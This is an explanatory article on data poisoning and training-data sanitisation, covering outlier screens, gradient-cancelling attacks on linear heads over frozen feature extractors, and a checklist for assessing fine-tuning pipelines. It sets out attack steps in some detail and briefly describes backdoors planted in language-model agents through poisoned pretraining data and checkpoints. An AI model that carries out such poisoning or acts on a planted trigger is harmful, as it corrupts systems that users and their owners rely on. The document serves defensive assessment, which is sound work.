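# Detecting unconstrained data poisons and assessing fine-tuning pipelines that do not sanitise their training data

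## The basics of data poisoning, sanitisation and fine-tuning

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished model or the computers that run it, only a way to get examples into the training data. An organisation that trains on web pages, customer feedback or purchased labels offers several such ways. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) observe in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that opening a user account may be enough.

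The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. It considers poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists a few cases, all involving systems that kept learning from whatever data they received. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay through conversation, and it went offline in less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour, and someone fed near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the real ransomware.

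### How one example changes a model

Suppose a spam filter looks only at the number of exclamation marks in a message. Its training set has three legitimate messages, with counts of 1, 2 and 3, and three spam messages, with counts of 7, 8 and 9. Training computes the mean of each class, which gives 2 and 8, and the filter assigns a new message to the class with the nearer mean. The decision boundary, where the classification changes, is 5, and the filter classifies all six training messages correctly.

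An attacker now adds a seventh message with 30 exclamation marks and the label "legitimate". The mean of the legitimate class rises from 2 to 9, and the boundary moves to 8.5. The legitimate mean is now above the spam mean, so the filter treats any message with fewer than 8.5 exclamation marks as spam. It sends all three legitimate messages to the spam folder and lets the spam message with 9 exclamation marks through. It classifies two of the original six messages correctly.

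If the attacker must instead stay within the range of real messages, one mislabelled message can have a count of at most 9. That count moves the legitimate mean to 3.75 and the boundary to about 5.9, and the classifier still labels all six messages correctly.

More clean data does not help much if nothing limits the attacker. With 300 legitimate messages averaging 2, a single message with 2,109 exclamation marks still drags the mean to 9. This is the toy version of a general warning from Steinhardt and colleagues: when the defender trains on everything, even one poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily. Training a larger model also means choosing the parameters that make the total error over all examples as small as possible, so every example exerts some pull on the result. (The mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the data, which is why the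 toy filter counts as a trained model at all.)

### Limits, labels and amounts

The message with 30 exclamation marks is an unconstrained poison, an example built with no limit on its size and no requirement to resemble real data. The message with 9 is a constrained poison, which the attacker has kept within a set limit. That limit may be the normal range of values, as here, or closeness to some real example. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) expresses such limits as a set Δ of admissible changes δ to an example, for instance all changes whose length stays under a fixed bound. In an unconstrained attack, Δ contains every possible change.

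An adaptive poison is a constrained poison whose limits the attacker chose so that it would pass one particular check. The attacker first works out what the defender will accept, then looks for the most harmful example within those limits.

The poisoning fraction, written ε_d, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. In the toy case it is 1/6. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds 1,500 poisoned images to the 50,000 clean training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, so ε_d = 0.03. Because the denominator counts only clean examples, a poisoning fraction of 1 means that half of the combined dataset is poison, and the fraction becomes infinite when the attacker has altered every example.

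A poison is usually called clean-label if an expert who looked at the example would agree with its label. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) takes this definition from earlier work. NIST instead emphasises whether the attacker controls the labelling. Attackers normally lack that control in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but anti-virus tools decide its label. The same poison can be clean-label under one definition but not the other. Lu and colleagues describe their poisons as clean-label because each keeps the label of the image it started from, but their unconstrained poisons have lost all visible trace of that image, and no expert would say that noise is correctly labelled "horse". Koh and colleagues also note that a clean-label poison may fool a person and still be a statistical outlier.

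### What the attacker is after

An indiscriminate attack tries to lower the model's overall accuracy. Security writers also call it an availability attack, because a model that is wrong often enough is effectively unavailable. NIST describes an early example in which attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the retrained spam filter began to throw away legitimate mail.

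A targeted attack causes errors on particular inputs while leaving general accuracy intact. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that floods a customer with spam mentioning a competitor's name. The customer's spam filter learns to associate the name with spam and then blocks the competitor's promotions.

A backdoor is behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In the best-known demonstration, researchers put a yellow sticker on some stop signs in a training set and labelled those images as speed-limit signs. The classifier trained on them classified ordinary stop signs correctly, but anyone could make it misclassify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign by adding a sticker.

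The attacker's goal affects how much they have to change and how soon the victim notices. An indiscriminate attack must shift the model's answers across a large share of inputs, whereas Koh and colleagues cite work in which about 50 poisoned examples were enough to cause an error on one chosen test image. But NIST points out that the damage from an indiscriminate attack usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. A backdoored model can show no loss of accuracy on the same test, because the test set does not contain the trigger.

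### Checking the data before training

Data sanitisation means finding suspicious examples and removing or repairing them before training. In the standard procedure, as set out by Koh and colleagues, the defender fits an anomaly detector to the whole dataset, including the poison, and uses it to score how unusual each example looks. The defender then discards every example whose score reaches a threshold and trains on the rest. An example x with label y is kept if s(x, y) < τ, where s is the score and τ is the threshold, which may differ from class to class. A score and its threshold together form a screen.

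For the spam filter, the score could be each message's distance from the mean of its own class. The legitimate mean after poisoning is 9, so the real legitimate messages score 8, 7 and 6, the spam messages score 1, 0 and 1, and the poison scores 21. A threshold of 10 removes only the poison, and retraining moves the boundary back to 5. The detection rate, the share of poisoned examples that the screen removes, is 100%. The false positive rate, the share of clean examples that it removes, is zero.

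The result depends on the threshold. Before the attack, no legitimate message lay further than 1 from its class mean, so a defender might well have chosen 5 as a generous threshold. With the poison in the data, that threshold removes the entire legitimate class, because the poison has moved the mean from which the screen measures distance.

Sanitisation comes from network security, where an anomaly sensor learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. If its training traffic contains an attack, the sensor can learn to treat that attack as normal. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), which later authors usually credit with the term "sanitisation", Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues split the traffic into slices of a few hours, trained a small model on each, and had the models vote on which packets to remove before the real training began. In an earlier paper by the same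 group, a sensor that had caught none of 99 worm packets caught all of them after its training data was sanitised this way, while its false alarms rose from 544 to 776. The method assumes that any one attack is confined to a few slices, which is reasonable for a worm outbreak but less so for an opponent who knows about the voting.

Many pipelines also contain quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove badly formed or low-value data. These can stop an extreme example of poison by accident, but they are not designed to find poison, so having one is not evidence that anyone has thought about attackers.

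Other defences act during or after training. Robust training leaves the data in place and changes the learning procedure so that no single example has much influence. The trainer might cap the size of the adjustment that each example can cause, or train several models on separate portions of the data and combine their predictions by voting. Checks after training examine the model. One well-known method, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small change to inputs that makes the model assign any of them to one particular class. In a backdoored model, this search is likely to find something close to the trigger. Cinà and colleagues distinguish six families of defence, two of which have confusingly similar names but do not clean the training set. "Model sanitisation" repairs a trained model, and "test data sanitisation" filters the inputs that users send to it.

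A defender's options depend on access. Sanitisation requires the training data, and robust training also requires control of the training run, so a customer who receives a finished model from a contractor can only check the model itself. Whoever runs a fine-tuning pipeline normally has both the data and control of the run, so sanitisation is the natural place to start. Attackers face what Cinà and colleagues describe as a trade-off between strength and stealth. A poison has to differ from the real examples of its class to affect the model, and that difference makes it detectable. An attacker can make the poison harder to detect by reducing the difference, but each poisoned example then has less effect.

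### Two kinds of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is any further training of a pre-trained model. Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most take one that somebody else has trained on a lot of general data and adapt it with a much smaller dataset of their own.

In the simpler kind of fine-tuning, the pre-trained network's weights stay frozen and it serves as a feature extractor, a function f that turns an input into a vector of numbers. A linear head, which is a single trainable layer, multiplies this vector by a table of weights to produce a score for each class. In one set-up used by Lu and colleagues, the vector has 512 entries and there are ten classes, so the head has 5,120 weights, plus ten constant terms. A poisoned example can change only the head, and it does so only through its feature vector f(x) and its label, however odd the original image is. Lu and colleagues assume that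 the extractor is trustworthy, but a real pipeline that downloads one would have to verify this separately. They use "fine-tuning" only for training a head on the same images used in pre-training and call it "transfer learning" when the images are new, though both are fine-tuning in the ordinary sense.

Instruction-tuning is the usual way to adapt a language model. Each training example pairs an instruction with a good response, such as a customer's question with the answer a support agent should give. Given the instruction, the model predicts the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and training raises the probability it gives to each correct next token. Training may update all the model's weights or only a small set of added ones. The examples normally have no class labels, so a screen that measures distance from a class mean can't be used until someone defines the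 groups. A response can also be harmful without being unusual as text.

### Whether anyone checks

At the IEEE's SaTML conference in 2024, Lu and colleagues asked whether an attacker can poison the training of a linear head when the extractor beneath it is fixed and sound. They found that the damage depended on whether the poisons were constrained. At a poisoning fraction of 0.03, one attack reduced accuracy by almost 30 percentage points when unconstrained, but by 2.5 points when its poisons had to resemble real images. They grant that the unconstrained poisons are easy to detect, but study them to show the threat to pipelines that do not sanitise their data, which they call "not uncommon in practice".

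That remark may well be true, but no citation, survey or example supports it. The larger figure is the one to plan for if hardly any pipelines run even a crude outlier check, but it describes a danger that nobody faces if they all do. The experiment cannot show how common such checks are, and a general statistic would only partly help someone responsible for one pipeline, who can inspect it directly. An assessor in that position would proceed roughly as follows.

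1. Understand how poisons with large perturbations do their damage and what makes them visible, so as to know what a check would have to catch.
2. Find out who can add or change training data and what the pipeline checks before training. This depends on provenance, a record of where each training example came from and who could change it.
3. Choose a screen that suits the data, and set its threshold with both the detection rate and the false positive rate in view.
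4. Test the screen with poisons that stay within its limits, since a screen that stops only extreme examples leaves constrained and adaptive poisons untouched.
5. If the pipeline fine-tunes a language model, treat the screening of text as a problem of its own.
6. Rate the threat that remains, given who can reach the data and what would get through.

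## Why poisons with large perturbations do damage and stand out

The attacker on the toy spam filter used a message with 30 exclamation marks because one message had to outweigh three. The same arithmetic applies to any average. Suppose n clean examples have mean m, and an attacker adds ε_d × n poisons whose own mean lies at a distance d from m. The mean of the combined dataset then moves by dε_d/(1 + ε_d). An attacker who wants to move it by an amount δ therefore has to put the average poison at a distance of

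d = δ(1 + ε_d)/ε_d.

Here δ is a shift in the mean of the dataset, whereas earlier it was a change to one example. The distance is about 34δ when ε_d is 3%, 11δ when it is 10%, and 2δ when it is 100%. In the toy case, one poison joined a class of three messages, so the fraction within that class was 1/3, and a shift of 7 required a distance of 28 from the old mean of 2. The formula fixes only the average distance, so the attacker can scatter the poisons or put them all at one point, but can't move some closer without moving others further out.

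A small number of poisons must lie far out relative to the shift δ they cause, but their visibility depends on how large a shift the damage requires. If the attacker has to move the mean by one standard deviation of the clean data, poisons at a distance of 34δ sit 34 standard deviations out, and any histogram will show them. If a twentieth of a standard deviation is enough, they sit only 1.7 standard deviations out, among plenty of clean examples.

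### From averages to trained models

A similar rule holds for models that aren't averages, as long as the amount of poison is small. It uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss (the model's error score) rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient until the gradient over the whole training set is zero.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that when the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum on the clean data, poison moves the trained weights by approximately −εH⁻¹g. Here ε is the poison's share of the combined dataset, so ε = ε_d/(1 + ε_d). The vector g is the average gradient on the poison minus the average gradient on the clean data, both taken at the clean model. H is the curvature of the clean loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move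 away from their best values. For estimating a mean, H is 1 and the formula reduces exactly to the leverage calculation.

The extra error on clean data grows with the square of this shift, because the clean model is at a minimum of that error. Half as much poison of the same kind therefore does about a quarter of the damage. The attacker can restore the damage by doubling g, since the damage depends only on the product of ε and g. The simplest way to get a larger gradient from an example is usually to make the example larger. The square rule is an approximation. When Halder and colleagues trained language models on randomly poisoned text, the damage followed a power law with a fractional exponent, which the smooth theory cannot produce.

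For linear classifiers there is also a ceiling on the damage, and it depends on how far the poisons may go. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, prove that the error rate after the best possible attack is at most

L + ε_d × ℓ(S).

L is the clean model's loss on clean data. S is the width of the region in which poisons may lie, measured along the direction the clean model uses to separate the classes. The function ℓ converts a distance on the wrong side of the boundary into a loss. For a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, ℓ(S) is 1 + S before any penalty on large weights. If nothing limits the poisons, S is infinite and the ceiling disappears, so this argument no longer rules out great damage, though it does not prove that unlimited poisons always cause it.

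The width S varies greatly between kinds of data. Suya and colleagues ran four leading attacks at a poisoning fraction of 3%, with no defence beyond each application's own limits. The best attack raised the error of a support vector machine by 2.7 percentage points in telling handwritten sixes from nines, but by 31.9 points on the Enron collection of spam and legitimate email. The permitted region was about four times as wide as the gap between the two classes for the digits, and about a hundred times as wide for Enron. These are correlations across seven datasets, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge, but they fit the theory well.

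An attacker who optimises only for damage will move the poisons as far as the limits allow. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) reproduced an earlier attack on a form of linear regression, using two-dimensional toy data. The poison moved to the edge of the region that the attacker had allowed, and a wider region would have made it more harmful and easier to spot. The paper notes that a pixel has a natural maximum but the count of a word in an email does not, so for some data the attacker chooses the limit. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) likewise describes damage-maximising poisons as far from the genuine data and easy to filter out, and finds that examples with only their labels flipped are harder to detect. An attacker who limits detectability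 also needs more poisons to reach the same goal, according to *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026).

### Gradient cancelling

The strongest of the attacks on pre-trained extractors that this section covers works backwards from the end of training. The attacker first picks a bad model, then builds poisons that bring training to rest there. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call this gradient cancelling and present it as a refinement of an earlier attack by Koh and colleagues. (Lu is also the first author of the 2024 paper on linear heads.)

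Let w be the weights of the bad model, μ the clean dataset and ν the set of poisons. Write g(μ) and g(ν) for the average gradients over the two sets at w. Training on the mixture can settle at w only if

g(μ) + ε_d g(ν) = 0.

When a model's weights are bad, the clean data pull them towards better values, so the poisons must pull back with equal total force to keep them where they are. When ε_d is 3%, the average pull of the poisons must be 33 times as strong as that of the clean data.

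The attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker obtains a target w by taking a trained model and overwriting its weights in a direction that raises the error. A limit on the relative size of the change, written ε_w, keeps the target from being absurd. This step is called parameter corruption, and on its own it would require access to the finished model.
2. The attacker computes g(μ) at the target. It stays fixed from then on.
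3. A random sample of clean examples, with their true labels, serves as the first version of the poisons.
4. The attacker computes g(ν) and measures what remains uncancelled, ½‖g(μ) + ε_d g(ν)‖². Each poison then moves a little in the direction that reduces this remainder. If the attacker has set limits, any poison outside them goes back to the nearest permitted point. This step repeats, 1,000 times in the 2023 experiments.
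5. To measure the damage, the experimenter trains a fresh model on clean and poisoned data together and tests it on clean examples.

Gradient cancelling does not require retraining the victim's model in its loop, whereas earlier attacks had to anticipate the effects of retraining at every step. One of these earlier attacks, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), tracks how each change to the poisons would alter the retrained model. On a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 3% poison, TGDA lowered accuracy by 5.54 points and gradient cancelling lowered it by 13.73.

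### A threshold for logistic regression

For some losses, a small amount of poison cannot produce certain bad models no matter where the attacker places it, even far from the clean data. Logistic regression is the clearest case.

For a linear model with weights w and an example x with label y = +1 or −1, the margin is t = y⟨w, x⟩, where ⟨w, x⟩ is the dot product. The margin is positive when the model classifies x correctly, and it grows with the model's confidence. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), and its gradient with respect to w is −yx/(1 + e^t). The dot product of this gradient with w is therefore −t/(1 + e^t).

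This quantity has no upper bound, since a confidently misclassified example has a very negative t. But it never falls below about −0.28, which it reaches at a margin of about 1.28. Beyond that margin, the target model already fits the example so well that the example has hardly any influence.

At a bad target, the clean data usually push towards smaller weights, that is, towards a model less sure of its wrong answers. Then ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is positive, and the poisons must push the weights back up, where each can contribute at most 0.28. In the 2023 paper, Lu and colleagues turn this into a threshold:

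τ = max{⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / W(1/e), 0}.

As before, w is the target model's weight vector and g(μ) is the average gradient of the loss over the clean dataset μ at w. W is Lambert's function, where W(z) is the number u that satisfies ue^u = z, and W(1/e) is about 0.28. If ε_d is below τ, no set of poisons can make training settle at w. If ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is negative, the poisons have to shrink the weights instead. They can do this with unlimited strength, so τ is zero and any amount of poison is enough.

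The paper includes a case small enough to check by hand. It has three clean examples with one feature each. Those at 1 and −1 are positive, and the one at 0 is negative. Logistic regression on these ignores the feature and gives every input a 2/3 chance of being positive. Suppose the attacker wants a model that gives 4/5 instead. The threshold is about 0.67 poisons per clean example, so the attacker needs two. Two positive examples at 0 are enough, since four of the five examples are then positive. A single poison is not enough, even if it is a million units away from the clean data.

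An attacker on logistic regression may still need large poisons, because the ceiling of 0.28 applies only along w. In directions at right angles to w, an example's gradient grows in proportion to the example's size, as it does for a mean. The clean gradient usually has components in many of these directions, and an attacker with few poisons needs large ones to cancel them. When τ is zero, the distance of the poisons in Lu and colleagues' construction grows roughly as 1/ε_d as ε_d becomes small.

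Least-squares regression has no threshold, so an attacker can reach any target at any poisoning fraction above zero, and a single point can suffice. The loss is ½(y − ⟨w, x⟩)², and its gradient is (⟨w, x⟩ − y)x. The inner product of the gradient with w is ⟨w, x⟩(⟨w, x⟩ − y), which an attacker who chooses x and y freely can make arbitrarily large in either direction. An example's influence on the fit therefore grows without limit as its error grows, and least squares has what statisticians call a breakdown point of zero. In a two-dimensional test, gradient cancelling reached the same target line at every fraction tried. The poisons lay far from the data when the fraction was small and moved closer as it rose. The toy spam filter has the same weakness, because a mean is a least-squares fit.

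### Large losses below the threshold

Poison fractions far below τ can still reduce accuracy substantially, so τ is not a safe level of poison. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the 2023 paper gives τ = 1.29, or 129 poisons for every 100 clean images. The target model was 21.69 points less accurate than the clean one. Gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by 19.98 points at the threshold and by 13.73 points at a fraction of 3%, which is less than a fortieth of the threshold.

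The threshold is for reaching an exact set of target weights. An attacker who falls short of it still moves the model part of the way there, and a model between the clean one and the target can be bad enough for the attacker's purpose.

A different target may make the same mistakes but need less poison. If the attacker halves every weight in a linear classifier, each input keeps its predicted class and only the confidence drops, yet τ usually falls. Lu and colleagues tried this with logistic regression on handwritten digits, where the first target was more confident than the attack required. Halving the weights lowered τ from 1.15 to 0.54 and raised the damage at 3% poison from 22.97 to 44.11 points.

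Finally, the proof is weaker for neural networks, where a poisoning fraction of at least τ is necessary to produce the target but may not be sufficient. The value of 1.29 comes from the two-class formula, which the paper reports was a better guide in practice. The proven bound for ten classes is about four times lower, at roughly 0.33, but a fraction of 3% is still below both.

### Poisoning a linear head on a frozen network

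A linear head on a frozen extractor is the simplest fine-tuning arrangement, and a common one. Suya and colleagues mention that Amazon's SageMaker service trains linear models on pre-trained extractors for image tasks. This arrangement is also close to the setting of the theory, since only a linear classifier is trained, with the feature vectors f(x) in place of x.

In their 2024 SaTML paper, Lu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the training data, the model with its pre-trained weights, and the training procedure. The attacker could add examples but not alter the clean ones. Gradient cancelling started from clean CIFAR-10 images and changed their pixels for up to 2,000 rounds. The target was a head corrupted in a single step with ε_w = 1. After each attack, the researchers trained a new head on the clean and poisoned images for 100 epochs (passes through the data), always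 from the same random starting point.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned its features from the CIFAR-10 images without labels, and the head then learned from the same images with labels. In another, a larger ResNet-50 had learned its features from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and CIFAR-10 was new to it. Adding 1,500 unconstrained poisons to 50,000 clean images lowered accuracy by 29.54 points in the first experiment and 39.35 points in the second. The paper's appendix repeats the second experiment with other extractors and tasks.

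| Feature extractor | Task for the head | Clean accuracy | Points lost at 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pre-trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 89.71% | 29.54 |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 39.35 |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.90% | 40.12 |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained on images with captions (CLIP) | CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 41.20 |
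| ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 79.90% | 36.78 |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet | PatchCamelyon (tumour tissue or not) | 79.12% | 49.05 |

The vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, gave the most accurate clean model by a wide margin but lost as much accuracy to poisoning as the others. Suya and colleagues found that better feature extractors made a linear head harder to poison, but their experiment required each feature of a poison to stay between the lowest and highest values found in clean data. The two results are compatible because better features widen the gap between classes, which should help when poisons have to stay close to the clean data but may help little when they can lie far from it.

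On PatchCamelyon, a two-class problem, the poisoned head was about 30% accurate, which is worse than random guessing. The attacker had only 150 poisons because the experiment used 5,000 clean images.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a head is easier to poison when the data are new to the extractor, and suggest that the change of domain is a large part of the reason. Their results on PatchCamelyon, whose tissue slides look nothing like ImageNet photographs, support this. However, their main comparison does not isolate the effect of the domain change, because the two extractors also differ in size, pre-training method, number of features (512 versus 2,048) and image resolution.

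Raising the share of poison above 3% added little to the loss. With the ResNet-18, the loss rose from 29.54 points at 3% to 36.06 at 10% and then stopped at 36.56, exactly the loss of the target head. With the ResNet-50, 3% poison already produced nine-tenths of the target's loss. These plateaus reflect the choice of target more than the limits of poisoning, since the attacker was only trying to copy that target.

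Removing the limits on perturbations was not enough by itself to do much damage. Unconstrained TGDA caused drops of only 4.28 and 5.19 points at 3% in the two main arrangements, although its poisons on the ResNet-50 were also meaningless noise. A large poison has to shift the model in a direction that helps the attacker, and the attacker uses most of its information to find that direction.

### How visible the poisons are

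At a poison fraction of 3%, gradient cancelling produced poisons about 100 times as large in magnitude as clean images for the ResNet-18 and about 290 times as large for the ResNet-50. At a fraction of 100%, they were about 5 and 14 times as large. The magnitude therefore falls by a factor of about 20 for each model, while the leverage formula predicts a factor of 17, from 34δ to 2δ. The close match may be partly luck, because the formula describes a mean and these poisons are pixel inputs to a deep network, but the theory does predict that the magnitude falls as the fraction rises.

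The poisoned images also become unrecognisable. Lu and colleagues show clean training images beside the poisons made from them, and the poisons contain only coloured noise. A person looking through a sample of the data would notice them at once, and a program that checked only the largest pixel value would also detect them.

Some pipelines could not receive such an image. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so it cannot record a value 100 times the maximum. Saving the poison as a normal image would cut its values back to that range and turn it into a constrained poison, though a badly designed one. To deliver the poison in its original form, the attacker needs a route that carries unrestricted numbers, such as arrays of decimals already decoded and scaled. Word counts, sums of money and sensor readings often have no natural maximum, so an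 unconstrained poison may be valid input in those kinds of data.

### Where the distortion comes from

The small number of poisons may not fully explain why they are so large. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues let the attacker insert feature vectors directly into the head's training data, as if the extractor had produced them, instead of altering images. With the ResNet-18 and a poison fraction of 3%, accuracy fell by 36.61 points, within a tenth of a point of the target, compared with 29.54 points for the images with large perturbations. The inserted vectors were only about 4% larger than normal ones, and at fractions of 20% or more they were within the normal range.

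The 1,500 poison vectors, though almost normal in size, may outweigh 50,000 clean ones because gradient cancelling depends on the average pull of the clean data. Individual clean examples pull in many different directions and largely offset one another, so their average can be far weaker than any one of them, while the poisons can all pull the same way. This would be the case of a twentieth of a standard deviation rather than a whole one, with the multiplier of 33 applied to a small quantity. This explanation is plausible, but Lu and colleagues do not measure the clean gradient in a way that would confirm or rule it out.

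The attacker can work out which feature vectors would ruin the head, but still has to find images that the frozen network will turn into those vectors. Most of the visible distortion, then, seems to come from this second step. A vector may have an ordinary value in each of its 512 entries and still be a combination that no natural photograph produces, so the search for an image that produces it leaves the space of natural images.

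Lu and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Researchers have known for years that a tiny, invisible change to an image can move its features a long way, so one would expect a small move in feature space to need only a tiny change to the image. But a poisoner must move the features close to particular points, whereas someone trying to fool a finished classifier can use any movement that crosses a boundary.

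The unconstrained attack does not penalise large perturbations, so the factor of 100 is where the search stopped, not necessarily the minimum. A later section covers an attack that targets the features while limiting the change to the image. It does much better than gradient cancelling under similar limits.

This matters to an assessor when a pipeline accepts feature vectors from outside, for example from a supplier who computes them to avoid sharing the original images. The attacker can then poison the feature vectors directly, without having to make an image that produces them. The resulting poison would be nearly normal in size, and there would be no image to inspect for visible noise.

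### When the whole network trains

Gradient cancelling behaves differently when training updates every weight. In the 2023 experiments on a ResNet-18, even unconstrained poisons kept most of the content of their source images. They also did less damage, 13.73 points compared with 29.54 for the frozen extractor. Limits on pixel values and appearance reduced the damage by about 27 points in the frozen case, while Lu and colleagues put the reduction for end-to-end training at about 10.

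When the feature extractor f is frozen, a poison x affects training only through its features f(x) and its label, so the attacker has to find an image that the fixed network maps to the required features. Training the extractor too removes this constraint, because the poison can then change f, including the early layers that respond to edges and textures, as well as the head.

A separate test in the 2024 paper supports the same conclusion. The attacker slightly changed all the CIFAR-10 training images, so ε_d was infinite. A network trained from random weights lost about 75 points of accuracy. Fine-tuning all the weights of a pre-trained network led to a loss of 26 points, and training only a head on a frozen extractor led to a loss of less than 8.

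The explanation is reasonable, but the comparison of the two gradient-cancelling experiments does not isolate it, because their targets differed. The target for end-to-end training was 21.69 points worse than the clean model, while the target for the frozen extractor was 36.56 points worse, so some of the extra distortion may be due to the more damaging target. The figures of 100 and 290 come from frozen extractors, and someone who fine-tunes all the weights of a network should not assume that poison will be so obvious.

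### Reading the unconstrained figure

A loss of 30 to 50 points at a poisoning fraction of 3% is a reasonable estimate of what an informed attacker could do to an image classifier of this kind if nobody looked at the data. Frederickson and colleagues note that an attack has no effect if the defender easily detects and removes the poisons. An assessor therefore needs to know both the size of the loss and how likely the poisons are to remain in the training data, and these experiments measure only the size of the loss.

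The figure is also not a maximum. It comes from the best attack that the experimenters tried, aimed at one target, and the halved weights in the 2023 paper show how much a better target can add. The figure also depends on the task. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) reports losses of up to 29 points on the Banknote dataset, but about one point or less on the Smarket dataset. The small loss on Smarket is not evidence of robustness, because the clean model was right only 51.2% of the time and its accuracy had almost no room to fall.

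Ordinary accuracy tests would also reveal damage this large, and the owner would probably not release the classifier. They would then have wasted a training run and would have to find the cause. The attack can still be serious if a system retrains automatically every night and nobody reads the test results.

The experiments assume that the attacker has access to the clean training data, the exact extractor and the training procedure. The obvious objection is that hardly any real attacker knows so much. Suya and colleagues make the same assumption, and Lu and colleagues concede in the conclusion of their 2023 paper that it may often be unrealistic. An outsider who can submit a few images to a company's training set normally has no copy of the rest.

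Frederickson and colleagues defend assuming the worst case by arguing that security should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. They add that an attacker with partial knowledge can collect similar data, train a substitute model and design the poison against it. Their argument is fairly strong for a linear head. Many organisations download their extractor from a public source, as Lu and colleagues did for their ImageNet and CLIP experiments, so an attacker who guesses the right extractor has its exact weights. Training a linear head is a standard procedure, and its details have little effect on the result. The attacker may still lack the clean data, but gradient cancelling uses them mainly through an average gradient, which a modest sample of similar images might estimate well.

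It might, but the 2024 experiments did not test an attacker with substitute data, so they do not show how much of the 30 to 50 points would remain. The objection is stronger where an organisation trains a private network on private data, because the attacker must then guess both. It is therefore worth an assessor asking whether the extractor is secret, who can submit examples and in what form. If the extractor is public and the data resemble publicly available data, it is prudent to plan for the full 30 to 50 points.

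## Finding out who can add data and what is checked before training

The losses of 30 to 50 points in the previous section are based on the assumptions that an attacker can supply about 3% of the data and that nobody inspects it. An assessor can usually check both assumptions for a particular pipeline by reading its access lists, upload forms, supplier contracts and data-preparation code. When interviewing staff, narrow questions work better than "Do you filter your training data?", because staff can truthfully answer yes to that if the pipeline only rejects corrupt files.

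1. Who can add, change or relabel a training example at any point before training? Candidates include customers, labelling contractors, data suppliers, the owners of websites that the pipeline copies, and staff who can write to the storage.
2. How many examples could any one of them supply, as a share of the whole dataset and of its smallest class?
3. In what form does the data arrive: ordinary files, arrays of numbers, feature vectors or text?
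4. Which checks run, at what stage, and what happens to an example that fails?
5. Where did the pre-trained model come from, and who could have changed it?
6. Which records prove the answers?

Permission to read the data is separate from permission to change it. Read access helps an attacker design poison, since gradient cancelling starts from the clean data, but the attacker needs write access to get the poison into the training set. An organisation with strict privacy rules may tightly restrict who can read the data but barely restrict who can write to it. For instance, a public feedback form accepts entries from anyone, even though outsiders cannot read the collected responses.

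The share of the data that someone can supply is best counted by person, not by account. If each account can contribute ten examples, someone with a thousand free accounts can contribute ten thousand. A person's share of a single class can also be much larger than their share of the whole dataset. In a dataset with ten equal classes, a person who supplies 1% of the examples and gives them all the same label adds about one example for every ten clean ones in that class.

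Data can change form before training. A pipeline may accept only ordinary image files, which cannot hold extreme pixel values, and then store the decoded arrays in a shared folder to speed up training. Anyone who can write to that folder can add arrays with pixel values that the image files could not hold.

### Datasets and checkpoints

Poison can enter a fine-tuned model through the fine-tuning data or through the model that the organisation started from. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026) described both routes for Microsoft, focusing on coding agents, which are language models that write and run code. They warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both lead to an attacker's code running on someone else's machine. Screening the fine-tuning data does not protect against a checkpoint that was already poisoned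 when the organisation downloaded it.

The checkpoint's publisher could inspect all of its own training examples and still unknowingly release a backdoored model, because a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive later training on clean data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) describes language models of up to 4 billion parameters that were trained from scratch on text containing 0.1% poison. Further training on clean data turned them into agents that operate a computer's command line. The largest agent behaved normally without the trigger, but ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present.

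### How much of the data outsiders supply

The most detailed figures on access come from a survey that Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) ran between April and July 2023 and reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They asked 271 people who worked directly with AI models or their data whether a third party could access the training data and what percentage of it came from public sources. The training data was inaccessible for 71.6% of respondents and public for 6.6%.

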